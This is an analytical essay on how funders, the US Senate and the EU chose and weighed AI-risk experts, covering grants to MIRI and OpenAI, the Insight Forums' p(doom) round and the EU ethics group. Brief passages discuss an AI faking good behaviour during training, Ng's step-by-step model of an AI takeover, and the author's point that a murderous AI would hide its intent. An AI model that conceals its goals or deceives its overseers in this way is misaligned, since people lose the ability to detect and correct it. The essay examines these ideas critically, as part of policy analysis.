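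Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007 from people who later became part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. They pointed him to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in California. He found the arguments fascinating but felt unqualified to judge them, so he looked at who endorsed MIRI. No impressive computer scientist did, and he inferred that the real experts had strong objections they hadn't bothered to write down.

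In 2012 Karnofsky published his guess at the main objection to MIRI's view. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would act as an agent, pursuing goals of its own. Karnofsky thought people could build it as a tool that would work out answers and let its users decide how to act on them. His friends in technical jobs found the idea natural, and none of the MIRI supporters he spoke to had a good reply.

Karnofsky gave up the inference over the next three years. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. They told him that most of their colleagues had no interest in the subject or feared looking unserious if they discussed it. Those colleagues did not seem to have an unstated refutation. When Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication, he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, since it made much the same case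 as MIRI. But Russell agreed with its central worry, the published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky, and nobody he read used the argument about tools and agents. Reports from Puerto Rico settled the matter for him, although he noted that the open letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom.

Experts' silence is evidence against an argument if they have read it, because they would be more likely to stay silent about a bad argument than a good one. If they have never read it, they will be silent either way. By his own account, Karnofsky's mistake in 2012 was to assume that such an important subject must already have experts. He came to believe that no established field had expertise in AI risk, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

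Argument was only part of what changed Karnofsky's mind. He had read some machine learning, and what he learned about systems trained by trial and error made agents look easier to build than he had supposed. But his evidence about what AI researchers privately thought came largely from his friends, and researchers who befriended him may not have held typical views. He also resolved to give more weight to arguments that were getting attention within effective altruism. Levy says novices do something similar when they extend the trust they already have. The new rule would help when the community was right about something the universities had missed, but it would also make the community's mistakes harder to notice.

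### Reading MIRI's papers

By 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to fund MIRI itself, and it put unusual effort into the decision. MIRI was working on what it called agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should behave. Much of this work concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet had time to prove or disprove.

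According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI chose five of its best recent results for review, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request so that the funder could see what another new employee might add. Two of four technical advisers read each of the first four results. The advisers were Amodei, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah, all young researchers in or near machine learning. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all anonymous, wrote outside reviews. The fifth result was unfinished and confidential, so only Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its programme would make AI safer. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day.

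Reviewers mostly found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for one paper on machine-checked proofs. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. They agreed that the programme was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. The staff also disliked how MIRI communicated, and believed it had put some mainstream researchers off the subject.

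MIRI told Open Philanthropy in advance that reviewers with limited time were unlikely to be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the bad reviews were not useful evidence about its progress. But any research group could say this, and an outsider who accepts the excuse can find out that the group is failing only by waiting for results. Open Philanthropy didn't entirely accept it, but saw no better test.

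Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 anyway. It had considered sums from nothing up to $1.5 million a year, and chose an amount meant to show that it saw real value in MIRI without endorsing it fully. The staff gave several reasons for making a grant. They were unsure of their own assessment, and Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. They wanted some researchers in the field who expected the standard methods to fail. They credited MIRI with describing early on the problem of giving an AI the values its makers intend, and they thought its staff deserved something for the time the review had taken. They also mentioned that MIRI shared their values.

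The quality of the papers therefore affected the size of the grant more than the decision to make it. That is defensible if a funder is making many long-shot bets, since one success can make up for many failures. But most of the other reasons for the grant relied on the judgment of people already convinced that AI risk mattered.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount. It said the main reason was one very favourable review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and highly regarded in machine learning, both generally and by at least one of the funder's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic. Its advisers' views, on balance, still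 left it sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

A single enthusiastic review could be due to chance. To use invented numbers, if a funder consults ten qualified people, and each has a 10% chance of loving any difficult piece of mathematics, good or bad, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. But the outside reviewers of 2016 had not seen logical induction, so the funder wasn't just asking again until it got the answer it wanted. One enthusiast is also reasonable grounds for raising a small probability of a large success, which is all the staff said they had done. Their second reason was unrelated to MIRI's work. They had made more grants in the field, so they worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

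AI has since advanced through deep learning, the case in which the advisers expected agent foundations to help least. So far, their doubts seem more accurate than the enthusiast's review, though no one knows what future systems will need. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2,652,500 in 2019, on the recommendation of a committee set up to support effective altruist organisations.

### Thirty million dollars for a board seat

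In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory little more than a year old. The grant was 60 times the size of the first grant to MIRI, but involved no comparable review of papers. Open Philanthropy (2017) justified the grant by the partnership that came with it, under which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

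OpenAI had first asked the funder for money for safety research, and the funder answered with this larger proposal. The funder's reasoning was roughly that the danger would matter most if transformative AI came within about 20 years. In that case, OpenAI would probably be one of the most important organisations in the world, with far more influence than any group that only studied risk. The funder thought a seat on OpenAI's board would let it learn how the field worked, get to know the best researchers, and perhaps steer the company towards caution.

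MIRI's reviewers judged the quality of its research, whereas OpenAI's funder considered who would have power and sought influence over their decisions. The funder's forecast of OpenAI's capabilities was excellent, since very few people in 2017 would have picked a small San Francisco laboratory as a future leader of a world industry. It is much harder to establish whether the board seat made AI safer, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky on the board.

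The grant page ends with a list of personal ties. Amodei and Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote on the page that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading laboratories "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", so its judgement of OpenAI relied partly on people who worked there.

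The funder deserves credit for the disclosure, and the advisers were right about OpenAI's importance. Friends inside an organisation often know more about it than strangers do. But readers of the page could not separate that knowledge from loyalty, so they had to trust that Karnofsky had.

Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI had wealthy backers and did not much need Open Philanthropy's money, but gained the approval of a funder known for caring about safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy's own conduct supports part of his point. It kept MIRI's first grant small, rather than giving $1.5 million a year, partly to avoid signalling too much approval. This suggests that the $10 million a year it gave OpenAI also signalled approval.

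Other grants involved similar ties. When Open Philanthropy joined the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round, it disclosed that one applicant was a friend of several of its staff and a paid adviser, that a former head of MIRI now worked for GiveWell, and that MIRI's head at the time shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Dewey helped the institute run that round, then joined Open Philanthropy, where he assessed MIRI. Christiano and Steinhardt won grants in the round and reviewed MIRI's papers the following year. The field had only a few dozen people, so it would have been hard to find knowledgeable reviewers who didn't know each other.

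### Paying to be proved wrong

Funders who suspect that the people around them think alike can offer prizes to outsiders who disagree. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried this in September 2022, when it planned to spend heavily on reducing risks from AI. Its staff published their own probabilities and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who changed them substantially. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15%, assuming that someone built artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) by 2070. The top prize was for an argument that moved this figure below 3% or above 75%.

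The design was unusually clear because the fund had committed itself to numbers that critics could dispute. But the fund's staff still judged whether they had been persuaded, and admitting it would have meant paying out a prize. Nobody found out how well the design worked, because FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and the prizes were never awarded.

Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023, the AI Worldviews Contest, which offered $225,000 for essays on when such AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. It rewarded essays for being useful rather than for moving a stated probability by a set amount. Two essays shared first place and won $50,000 each. In one, the economists Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expect to be very rich soon, or dead, have little reason to save, so interest rates would have to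 be high to attract savings. Long-term rates were low, and the economists concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI to bring either outcome within 30 years. In the other, Quintin Pope disputed some AI safety researchers' argument that human abilities had leapt ahead of the aims evolution had "trained" into us, and that AI's abilities might likewise leap ahead of the aims trained into it. He argued that engineers train AI too differently from evolution for the comparison to be very informative.

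David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff won the second prizes, and Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won the third. Wheaton argued that an AI had less than a 1% chance of learning by default to fake good behaviour during training. Most of the winning essays made the danger look smaller or more distant than people in AI safety commonly thought, so the judges were at least willing to pay their critics.

Open Philanthropy's announcement of the winners reported no change of mind, gave no revised probabilities and warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the essays. It named a forecasting tournament on existential risks, held outside the contest, as a strong challenge to the funder's views, and the tournament's organisers received a separate $75,000. A contest like this can bring an unfamiliar argument to a funder's attention. But Open Philanthropy did not publish its estimates from before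 and after the contest, which it would have needed to do to show that it listens to such arguments.

### Who set the standards?

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treated prizes like these as part of a larger pattern. They studied how people in AI safety decide what counts as knowledge, looking at web forums and career advice, forecasting, technical research, and prize competitions. They criticised the community for recruiting people and producing knowledge in ways that reinforce each other. A student might come across the community's arguments on a forum, get career advice from people who accept them, and later win a prize for work that the same people judge. Members then move into companies, universities and policy organisations, some in posts that philanthropists fund, where outsiders see them as independent experts.

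The grants of 2015 to 2017 partly support this. The same few people appear as applicants, reviewers, advisers and employees of the organisations under review. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) describes the wider AI community, including academics and employees of technology companies, as an "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared beliefs and a common policy aim. He counts its cohesion as one reason for its political success. Belfield was a sympathiser who worked at the Cambridge centre that had helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting. But his observation should concern legislators, because a more cohesive group is likely to be more persuasive even though each further member's agreement is worth less as evidence.

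Outside checks were also scarce. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) noted that AI safety still had no independent conference, and that its researchers showed little interest in society beyond threats to human survival. For *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, and even on Navaie's figures the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten seriously discussed their own limitations.

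The community's best reply, from Karnofsky, is that the established fields were not studying the problem, so there was nobody else to ask. This was largely true in 2015. A funder who waited for universities to set up AI risk departments would have funded nothing, and the Future of Life Institute did try to draw outsiders in, giving many of its grants to computer scientists at universities such as Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The lack of outside experts explains why the first people in the field had to judge one another, but it doesn't make their judgments more reliable. It was also a weaker excuse by 2023, when many more machine-learning researchers were taking the subject seriously. Even in 2016, Open Philanthropy found seven professors with no stake in MIRI to read its papers, but it commissioned no such reviews for the OpenAI grant, which was 60 times as large.

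## Whom did the US Congress hear, and what moved legislators?

The US government first consulted widely on AI in 2016, mostly in public. That spring and summer, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held workshops with universities, from Seattle to New York, and received 161 responses to an open call for comments. In October a committee of officials published a report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee agreed with what it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts, that AI with general human abilities was at least decades away. It based its advice on long-term risk on this forecast, concluding that worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on policy for now and that the best way to prepare for distant dangers was to deal with the safety, security and privacy problems AI already caused.

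### Six public hearings

Congress took up these questions in earnest after ChatGPT came out. Between May 2023 and September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, held six hearings on AI oversight. It first heard Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. In July 2023 it heard Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, who warned that AI might soon help people make biological weapons. That September it heard executives from Microsoft and Nvidia and a law professor. The 2024 hearings covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of insiders, including a former OpenAI employee.

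In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the 15 hours of testimony. She writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but her list has 21 names. Eight worked only for technology companies. Another three, including Bengio, are listed as both researchers and industry people, and two more had left the industry. The industry's share was therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on how many of those last five are counted.

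The most important hearing on extinction risk, held in July, was one-sided. All three witnesses had signed the statement on extinction risk two months earlier, and none represented the many researchers who thought the fear baseless.

Leach found that industry witnesses kept making three assumptions, which senators accepted: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop its development, and American companies had to lead because they would build in American values. Altman told the senators that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that its current systems couldn't. Leach shows that at the next hearing Blumenthal left out this caveat and listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses". People outside the companies, including some who thought AI was dangerous, were also optimistic about its benefits. Russell, who had come to warn the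 senators, put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

Leach's evidence that senators learned these ideas from industry is weaker. She quotes Nvidia's chief scientist saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker used it in May, before the scientist testified in September. Senator Chris Coons also raised the Chinese Communist Party's plans for AI at the first hearing, before either of the executives she quotes on rivalry with other countries had appeared. Politicians and executives may have got these ideas from the same newspapers. Leach also gives examples rather than counts, so readers can't tell how often anyone disagreed.

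Blumenthal's remarks suggest that he accepted the experts' claim about AI capabilities but rejected the policy advice that came with it. He thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, which is far from the White House's view in 2016. But in front of Bengio and Russell, two leading signatories of the pause letter, he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush. His doubt was reasonable, since a senator knows more than two computer scientists do about what Congress would be willing to stop, but it doesn't follow that a pause would have been a bad idea.

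### 165 seats behind closed doors

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. In the autumn of 2023 he held nine "AI Insight Forums" with one other Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The hosts invited the guests and kept out the press and the public. Outsiders know about the forums from official statements and from guests who talked to reporters. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), on the news site Tech Policy Press, collects much of this information.

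*2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in *Fortune*, gives the usual figure of 165 guests for the whole series. That figure counts seats rather than individual guests, since Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, each came twice.

Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg were among the 22 guests at the first forum on 13 September, along with the heads of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM. About 60% of the guests were public figures from well-known technology companies. A guest list from CDIA, a trade association, also includes Deborah Raji, who studies the failures of AI systems, and Janet Murguía, head of the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS, so Lazzaro is wrong to say that all the guests were technology executives. More than 65 of the 100 senators attended, though they could not ask questions.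 Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Senator Cynthia Lummis had expected very little but said she learned a lot.

Schumer told reporters afterwards that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and he counted this as consensus. But the question was as broad as the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter. People who wanted a new licensing agency could raise their hands alongside people who wanted existing agencies to issue some guidance. It would also have been hard to keep a hand down in front of two-thirds of the Senate.

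Later guest lists were more mixed. By Miller's count, 44 of the first 108 guests came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities. In Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), a dozen advocacy groups put the technology industry's share at 41% for the whole series, somewhat more than industry's share of the people quoted on AI in British and German newspapers. Unions had about one seat in eleven, and five of those seats were at a single forum on the workforce, where union leaders made up a third of the guests. At the last forum, on national security, only three of the 21 guests came from unions or civil liberties groups. Schumer put his first few questions to Schmidt, who asked for more government money for AI.

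The advocacy groups complained that the senators had included academics, unions and civil society but then marginalised them. Nobody can check this without a transcript, and a count of seats wouldn't show it, but a few guests' accounts suggest the same. The forum on "high impact" uses of AI gave 16 people two hours, or seven and a half minutes each if no senator spoke. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity in technology, told Miller there wasn't time to raise her hand again and discuss bias in banking. Several people in the room said that Hoan Ton-That, whose company Clearview AI sells facial recognition to the police, spoke for a notable amount of time.

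There was also a case for holding the forums in private. Mike Capps, who runs an AI company and attended the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that the senators asked strong, well-informed questions and that nobody was trying to create a moment for television. He also saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes. Capps may well be right about how the senators behaved, and it is easier for a senator to admit ignorance in private. But experts outside the room could not correct what those inside told the senators, so in Goldman's terms, the senators saw the debate but lost the chance to hear other specialists' verdicts on it.

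Far fewer senators attended once the celebrities stopped appearing. Miller lists only two, besides the four hosts, who attended any of the eighth forum, which was about doomsday scenarios. The celebrities' fame probably explains part of the drop, although the first forum also launched the series. Congressional staff, who do much of Congress's learning, kept attending. They included some fellows whose salaries came from outside donors.

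### Seventeen people and one question

The eighth forum, on 6 December, was the clearest case of legislators asking a group of experts about extinction. Its seventeen guests disagreed far more than the witnesses at Blumenthal's July hearing. Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, thought the danger was serious, while Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher who ran an investment fund for AI companies, thought it was negligible. The others included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the heads of two robotics and security companies, a specialist in biological threats and several people from think tanks and non-profits.

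In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer promised to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms". He then gave each of the seventeen participants thirty seconds or less to state their p(doom), the probability they assigned to AI causing an existential catastrophe, and a matching "p(hope)".

Nobody published a full list of the answers. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) quotes a participant who found the round "kind of surreal" and said that answers varied widely or that people declined to give one. Bourgon told Miller that his own figure was in the double digits. Russell, who rejected the question, said that a number of people answered zero. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave no figure but put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical and unproven dangers.

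Schumer's question about the probability of "doom" was poorly defined, even for people who believe in such numbers. Axios explained the term as meaning either that everyone dies or that AI does something disastrous for humanity, and Schumer apparently set no date. If one guest estimated the chance of extinction by 2050 and another the chance of any disaster in the next three centuries, their figures could differ widely even if they agreed about the risks.

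Averaging the guests' answers would not have helped, because the result depends on who was invited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten guests say zero and seven say 20%. The mean is 8% and the median is zero. If three of Bourgon's colleagues, who also say 20%, replace three of the doubters, the mean rises to 12% and the median to 20%. Schumer's staff could have produced either result unintentionally through their choice of guests.

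### Who said zero

Russell told Miller that the zeros "coincided almost perfectly" with the people who had a financial interest because they worked for AI companies or invested in them. He was also a little surprised that senators had invited people with a stake in denying extreme risk to discuss it.

If Russell remembered correctly, senators had good reason to discount those answers. But he was one of the main voices on the other side, and no list of names exists to check his account against. The causation might also run the other way, since people who think AI is harmless are more willing to put their money and careers into it. Russell's phrase "almost perfectly" also allows for exceptions, so it is unclear what Kaplan and Mądry said. Their companies' chief executives had signed the statement on extinction.

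Ng made the opposite accusation in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). He granted that some people who feared AI were sincere, but listed what others gained from the fear. Large companies could use it to obtain licensing rules that kept out smaller competitors, non-profits could raise funds "to fight the phantoms they conjured", and individuals got attention and speaking fees. The same discount therefore applies to Bourgon, whose institute depends on donations from people worried about AI, and to Ng, who has an investment fund. Attendees told Miller that when guests discussed whether companies were stoking alarm to capture their regulators, the group quickly dismissed the idea. The idea may have been wrong, or the group may have dismissed it because several of the companies were present.

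The most informative answers would have come from people speaking against their interests, such as an investor who gave a high risk estimate or a safety campaigner who gave a low one. If anyone gave such an answer, no guest told a reporter about it.

### Objections to the question

Russell himself complained that doom is "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because the outcome, unlike the weather, depends on what people decide. He was partly right, but a legislator choosing between laws still needs at least two probabilities, the chance of catastrophe with the law and the chance without it. Schumer asked for neither. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell gave no probability of extinction and instead asked to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show regulators that a system was safe before releasing it, as makers of medicines and aircraft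 do. Under such a rule, the senators would not have to settle the argument between Russell and Ng themselves, although a regulator would still have to decide what counts as proof.

Bourgon thought the exact figure hardly mattered. He found the chance unacceptably high whether it was a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) or a game of Russian roulette (about 17%). This argument works if everyone agrees that the chance lies in that range, but people in the room disputed that.

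Ng objected to collecting opinions at all. Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he argued that people overestimate the chance of vivid disasters, AI scientists included. He preferred to break a disaster into steps, estimate each one and multiply. For an AI takeover in the next 100 years he put the chance that a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at below 0.1%, the chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at below 1%, and the chance that it then gets the means to kill everyone at below 1%:

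$$0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0000001$$

The result is one in ten million. Ng offered it as an illustration, and nobody has reported what he said aloud in the forum. The inputs are opinions, and if each is ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low and the risk is one in 10,000. The later figures must also be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. An AI that had decided to kill everyone would presumably try to hide it, so other systems would be less likely to catch it than to catch an ordinary fault.

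For the first step, Ng relied on how well current systems behaved. The week after the forum, in his letter *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023), he described giving GPT-4 a pretend function that would start a nuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon emissions and said that humans were the main cause of them. GPT-4 never called the function, however he phrased the request. The test was evidence about one model in 2023, but his estimate covered a century.

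Still, Ng's method is better than Schumer's. If Russell had filled in the same three lines, the senators would have seen which step he and Ng disagreed about and could have asked for evidence on it.

In her written briefing for senators, Omaar (2023) pointed out that some experts warned of the risk, others dismissed it, and policymakers were "unable to know which group is right about the future". She compared the fear of AI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because physicists could answer the black-hole fear with evidence that cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions in nature for billions of years. There is no such record for machines cleverer than people. Omaar still proposed an institute to watch for signs of human-level AI, modelled on the search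 for extraterrestrial intelligence.

Janet Haven, head of the research institute Data & Society, objected to the subject of the forum. Hypothetical threats from AI are by definition "unprovable and unfalsifiable", she wrote in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), so Congress should start with harms that Americans already suffer, such as wrongful arrests and biased medical decisions. Laws that required testing and disclosure would then help against future dangers as well. The White House committee had said much the same in 2016. Haven is right that nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but claims about the steps that lead to it can be proved or disproved, and she cited researchers who had tested one, that AI could help to create new poisons and bioweapons.

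### What Schumer took from it

Schumer told reporters that the panel had been calmer than the public warnings, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Axios reported that some guests were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected. Young said afterwards that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that he wanted a way to measure them.

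In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer said "we can all agree" that AI has great potential as well as immediate and long-term risks, that open-source competition could help safety under certain conditions, that the country needs guardrails, and that research on alignment is "key to decreasing existential risk". Guests who had put that risk at zero could hardly agree with the last point, since a risk of zero cannot be decreased. They may have meant "very small", or Schumer may have claimed a consensus they had not reached in order to close the meeting.

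The forums led to a 31-page policy roadmap in May 2024 (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). The advocacy groups complained that it promised $32 billion for AI research and development but committed the Senate to no binding rules, and they blamed the guest list. Industry welcomed the roadmap, which is consistent with their explanation but also with a simpler one, that a divided Congress finds it easier to agree on spending than on regulation. Schumer and his co-hosts also chose the guests, so if the roadmap matched the guests' views, the guest list and the roadmap may both have reflected what the senators already wanted.

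Asking people for their p(doom) seemed bizarre in 2023. In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called it a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and the public.

### Stories, facts and clicks

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff tested what moves state legislators by varying what the legislators heard and comparing the results. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and invited them to a webinar about AI policy that December.

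Each office received one of six versions of the email at random. Some got a story, such as one about competition between the United States and China or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also differed in whether they stressed economic competition or ethics. The researchers measured whether anyone in the office clicked through to the material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

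*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, not better. The percentages are relative increases, so if 10% of the control offices had engaged, for example, the rates would be 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories. With about 2,400 offices in each group, chance alone often produces a difference of that size. The ethical and economic versions did equally well within each party. Offices engaged more in states that had not yet legislated on AI and in legislatures with more staff and money.

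A click shows that an email caught somebody's attention, quite possibly an aide's, but not that anyone believed the contents. A legislator can also attend a webinar and vote as before. Because the stories and the facts came from the same think tank, the experiment compared two ways of presenting a message. It can't show whether a Turing Award winner's name would have drawn more clicks than an unknown professor's. The examples the researchers describe concern arrests and rivalry with China, so it is a guess that a story about extinction would do as well. The experiment does rule out the idea that legislators respond only to stories, since facts from experts on a technical subject clearly did better than a plain introduction.

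Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, studied votes more directly, though not votes on AI. He opens with a prank from 1971, when the Texas House unanimously commended Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control". Zelizer argues that legislators have more information than they can read and don't know which of it to trust. The effects of information are difficult to study because party leaders and committees choose when to share what they know. If a senator who favours regulation invites Russell to speak and later votes for regulation, an observer can't tell whether Russell influenced the vote.

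Zelizer therefore ran field experiments in an unnamed state legislature on staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussion. He looked at which bills legislators co-sponsored and, for the discussions, how they voted. On average, information increased support for a bill by making legislators less uncertain about it, and it had the most effect on bills they were already inclined to like. Cues from colleagues determined far more positions than earlier research had suggested, and a briefing and a cue together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Group discussion seemed to reduce the gap between the parties.

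The last result fits Young's surprise, after six of the forums, at how little disagreement there had been over the role of government. This is weak support, because Young and his co-hosts chose to take part and no comparable group of senators was randomly assigned to stay away. The finding about colleagues probably matters more for AI. If the US Senate works like the legislature Zelizer studied, most senators will take their position on AI from a colleague who has studied it and never compare Russell's views with Ng's. The six senators who attended the doomsday forum could then influence many votes besides their own, and anyone who follows Schumer is also relying on his choice of guests.

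## How did Britain, the EU and the UN choose their expert panels?

Schumer and his co-hosts could invite whomever they liked. The European Commission and the United Nations (UN) advertised for members of their expert panels on AI and published their selection criteria. Britain appointed the members of one body directly and let governments and international organisations nominate advisers to another.

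### Fifty-two experts in Brussels

In March 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, invited applications for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which would write ethics guidelines and recommend policy. The Commission's *Call for Applications* required "proven and relevant competence and experience" in AI or a related area, such as law, neuroscience or the arts. Independent individuals also had to be free of conflicts of interest, but companies and other organisations did not. The head of the Commission's digital department would appoint the members, aiming to balance know-how and interests.

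The call allowed for up to 30 members. In June the Commission appointed 52, from nearly 500 applicants, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). One of them was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In slides for a meeting at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, and only four philosophers overall. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted lobbying associations with the companies and got 26, half the group. Later counts vary because some members left and the Commission replaced them, but industry has between 44% and 50% of the seats in all of them. That is slightly more than its 41% at Schumer's forums, which had no published rule about balance.

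Trade unions had one representative, Thiébaut Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), he got his seat only after a smaller affiliated union gave up its own. The article also cites internal documents showing that the Commission first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies. The selection criteria were public, though Weber complained that nobody knew them. They were so broad that officials could have used them to justify many different lists of 52 people.

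Breton (2022) defended the group's make-up in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, a reply to a question from the European Parliament. He noted that the group also had to recommend policy and investments, and said that it needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors. This is a fair reason to include companies, especially as they would have to follow the voluntary guidelines, but it does not explain why the group had so few other members. Breton listed data protection among the subjects the group had to cover, but Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that the group had no academic expert on it. By her count, the software company SAP in effect had three representatives: an employee, a lobbying association and the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

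### Two threats to walk out

The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by governments. Metzinger told EUobserver that the chair, a former Nokia executive, later instructed him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed. The published guidelines use the phrase "critical concerns" instead. A Microsoft executive welcomed this change in a public comment on the draft, according to the Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*. Metzinger accused industry of "ethics washing", by which he meant encouraging debates about ethics to delay or replace regulation.

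Other members disagreed with him. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobbying association DigitalEurope, said the work had been balanced. The fullest defence came from Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator at the Commission, writing in her own name. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, she argued that no faction could impose its views because the group had to adopt the guidelines by consensus. Any member could also refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but none did. Metzinger signed. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the document "a compromise of which I am not proud", though he also thought it the best of its kind in the world.

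Smuha is right that consensus stops a faction from forcing a sentence into a document, but a few members can still get one removed by threatening to leave, because the others will usually give up a sentence to keep them. Industry did not need half the seats to do this, and a handful of large companies would probably have been enough. Replacing some companies with campaigners might therefore have changed the guidelines less than the critics hoped.

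Metzinger overstated the problem when he complained that everything had become negotiable, because the guidelines advise against going ahead with a system when no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Less than three months later, the same group recommended that the EU consider binding rules, and the EU's AI Act eventually banned social scoring, one of his red lines.

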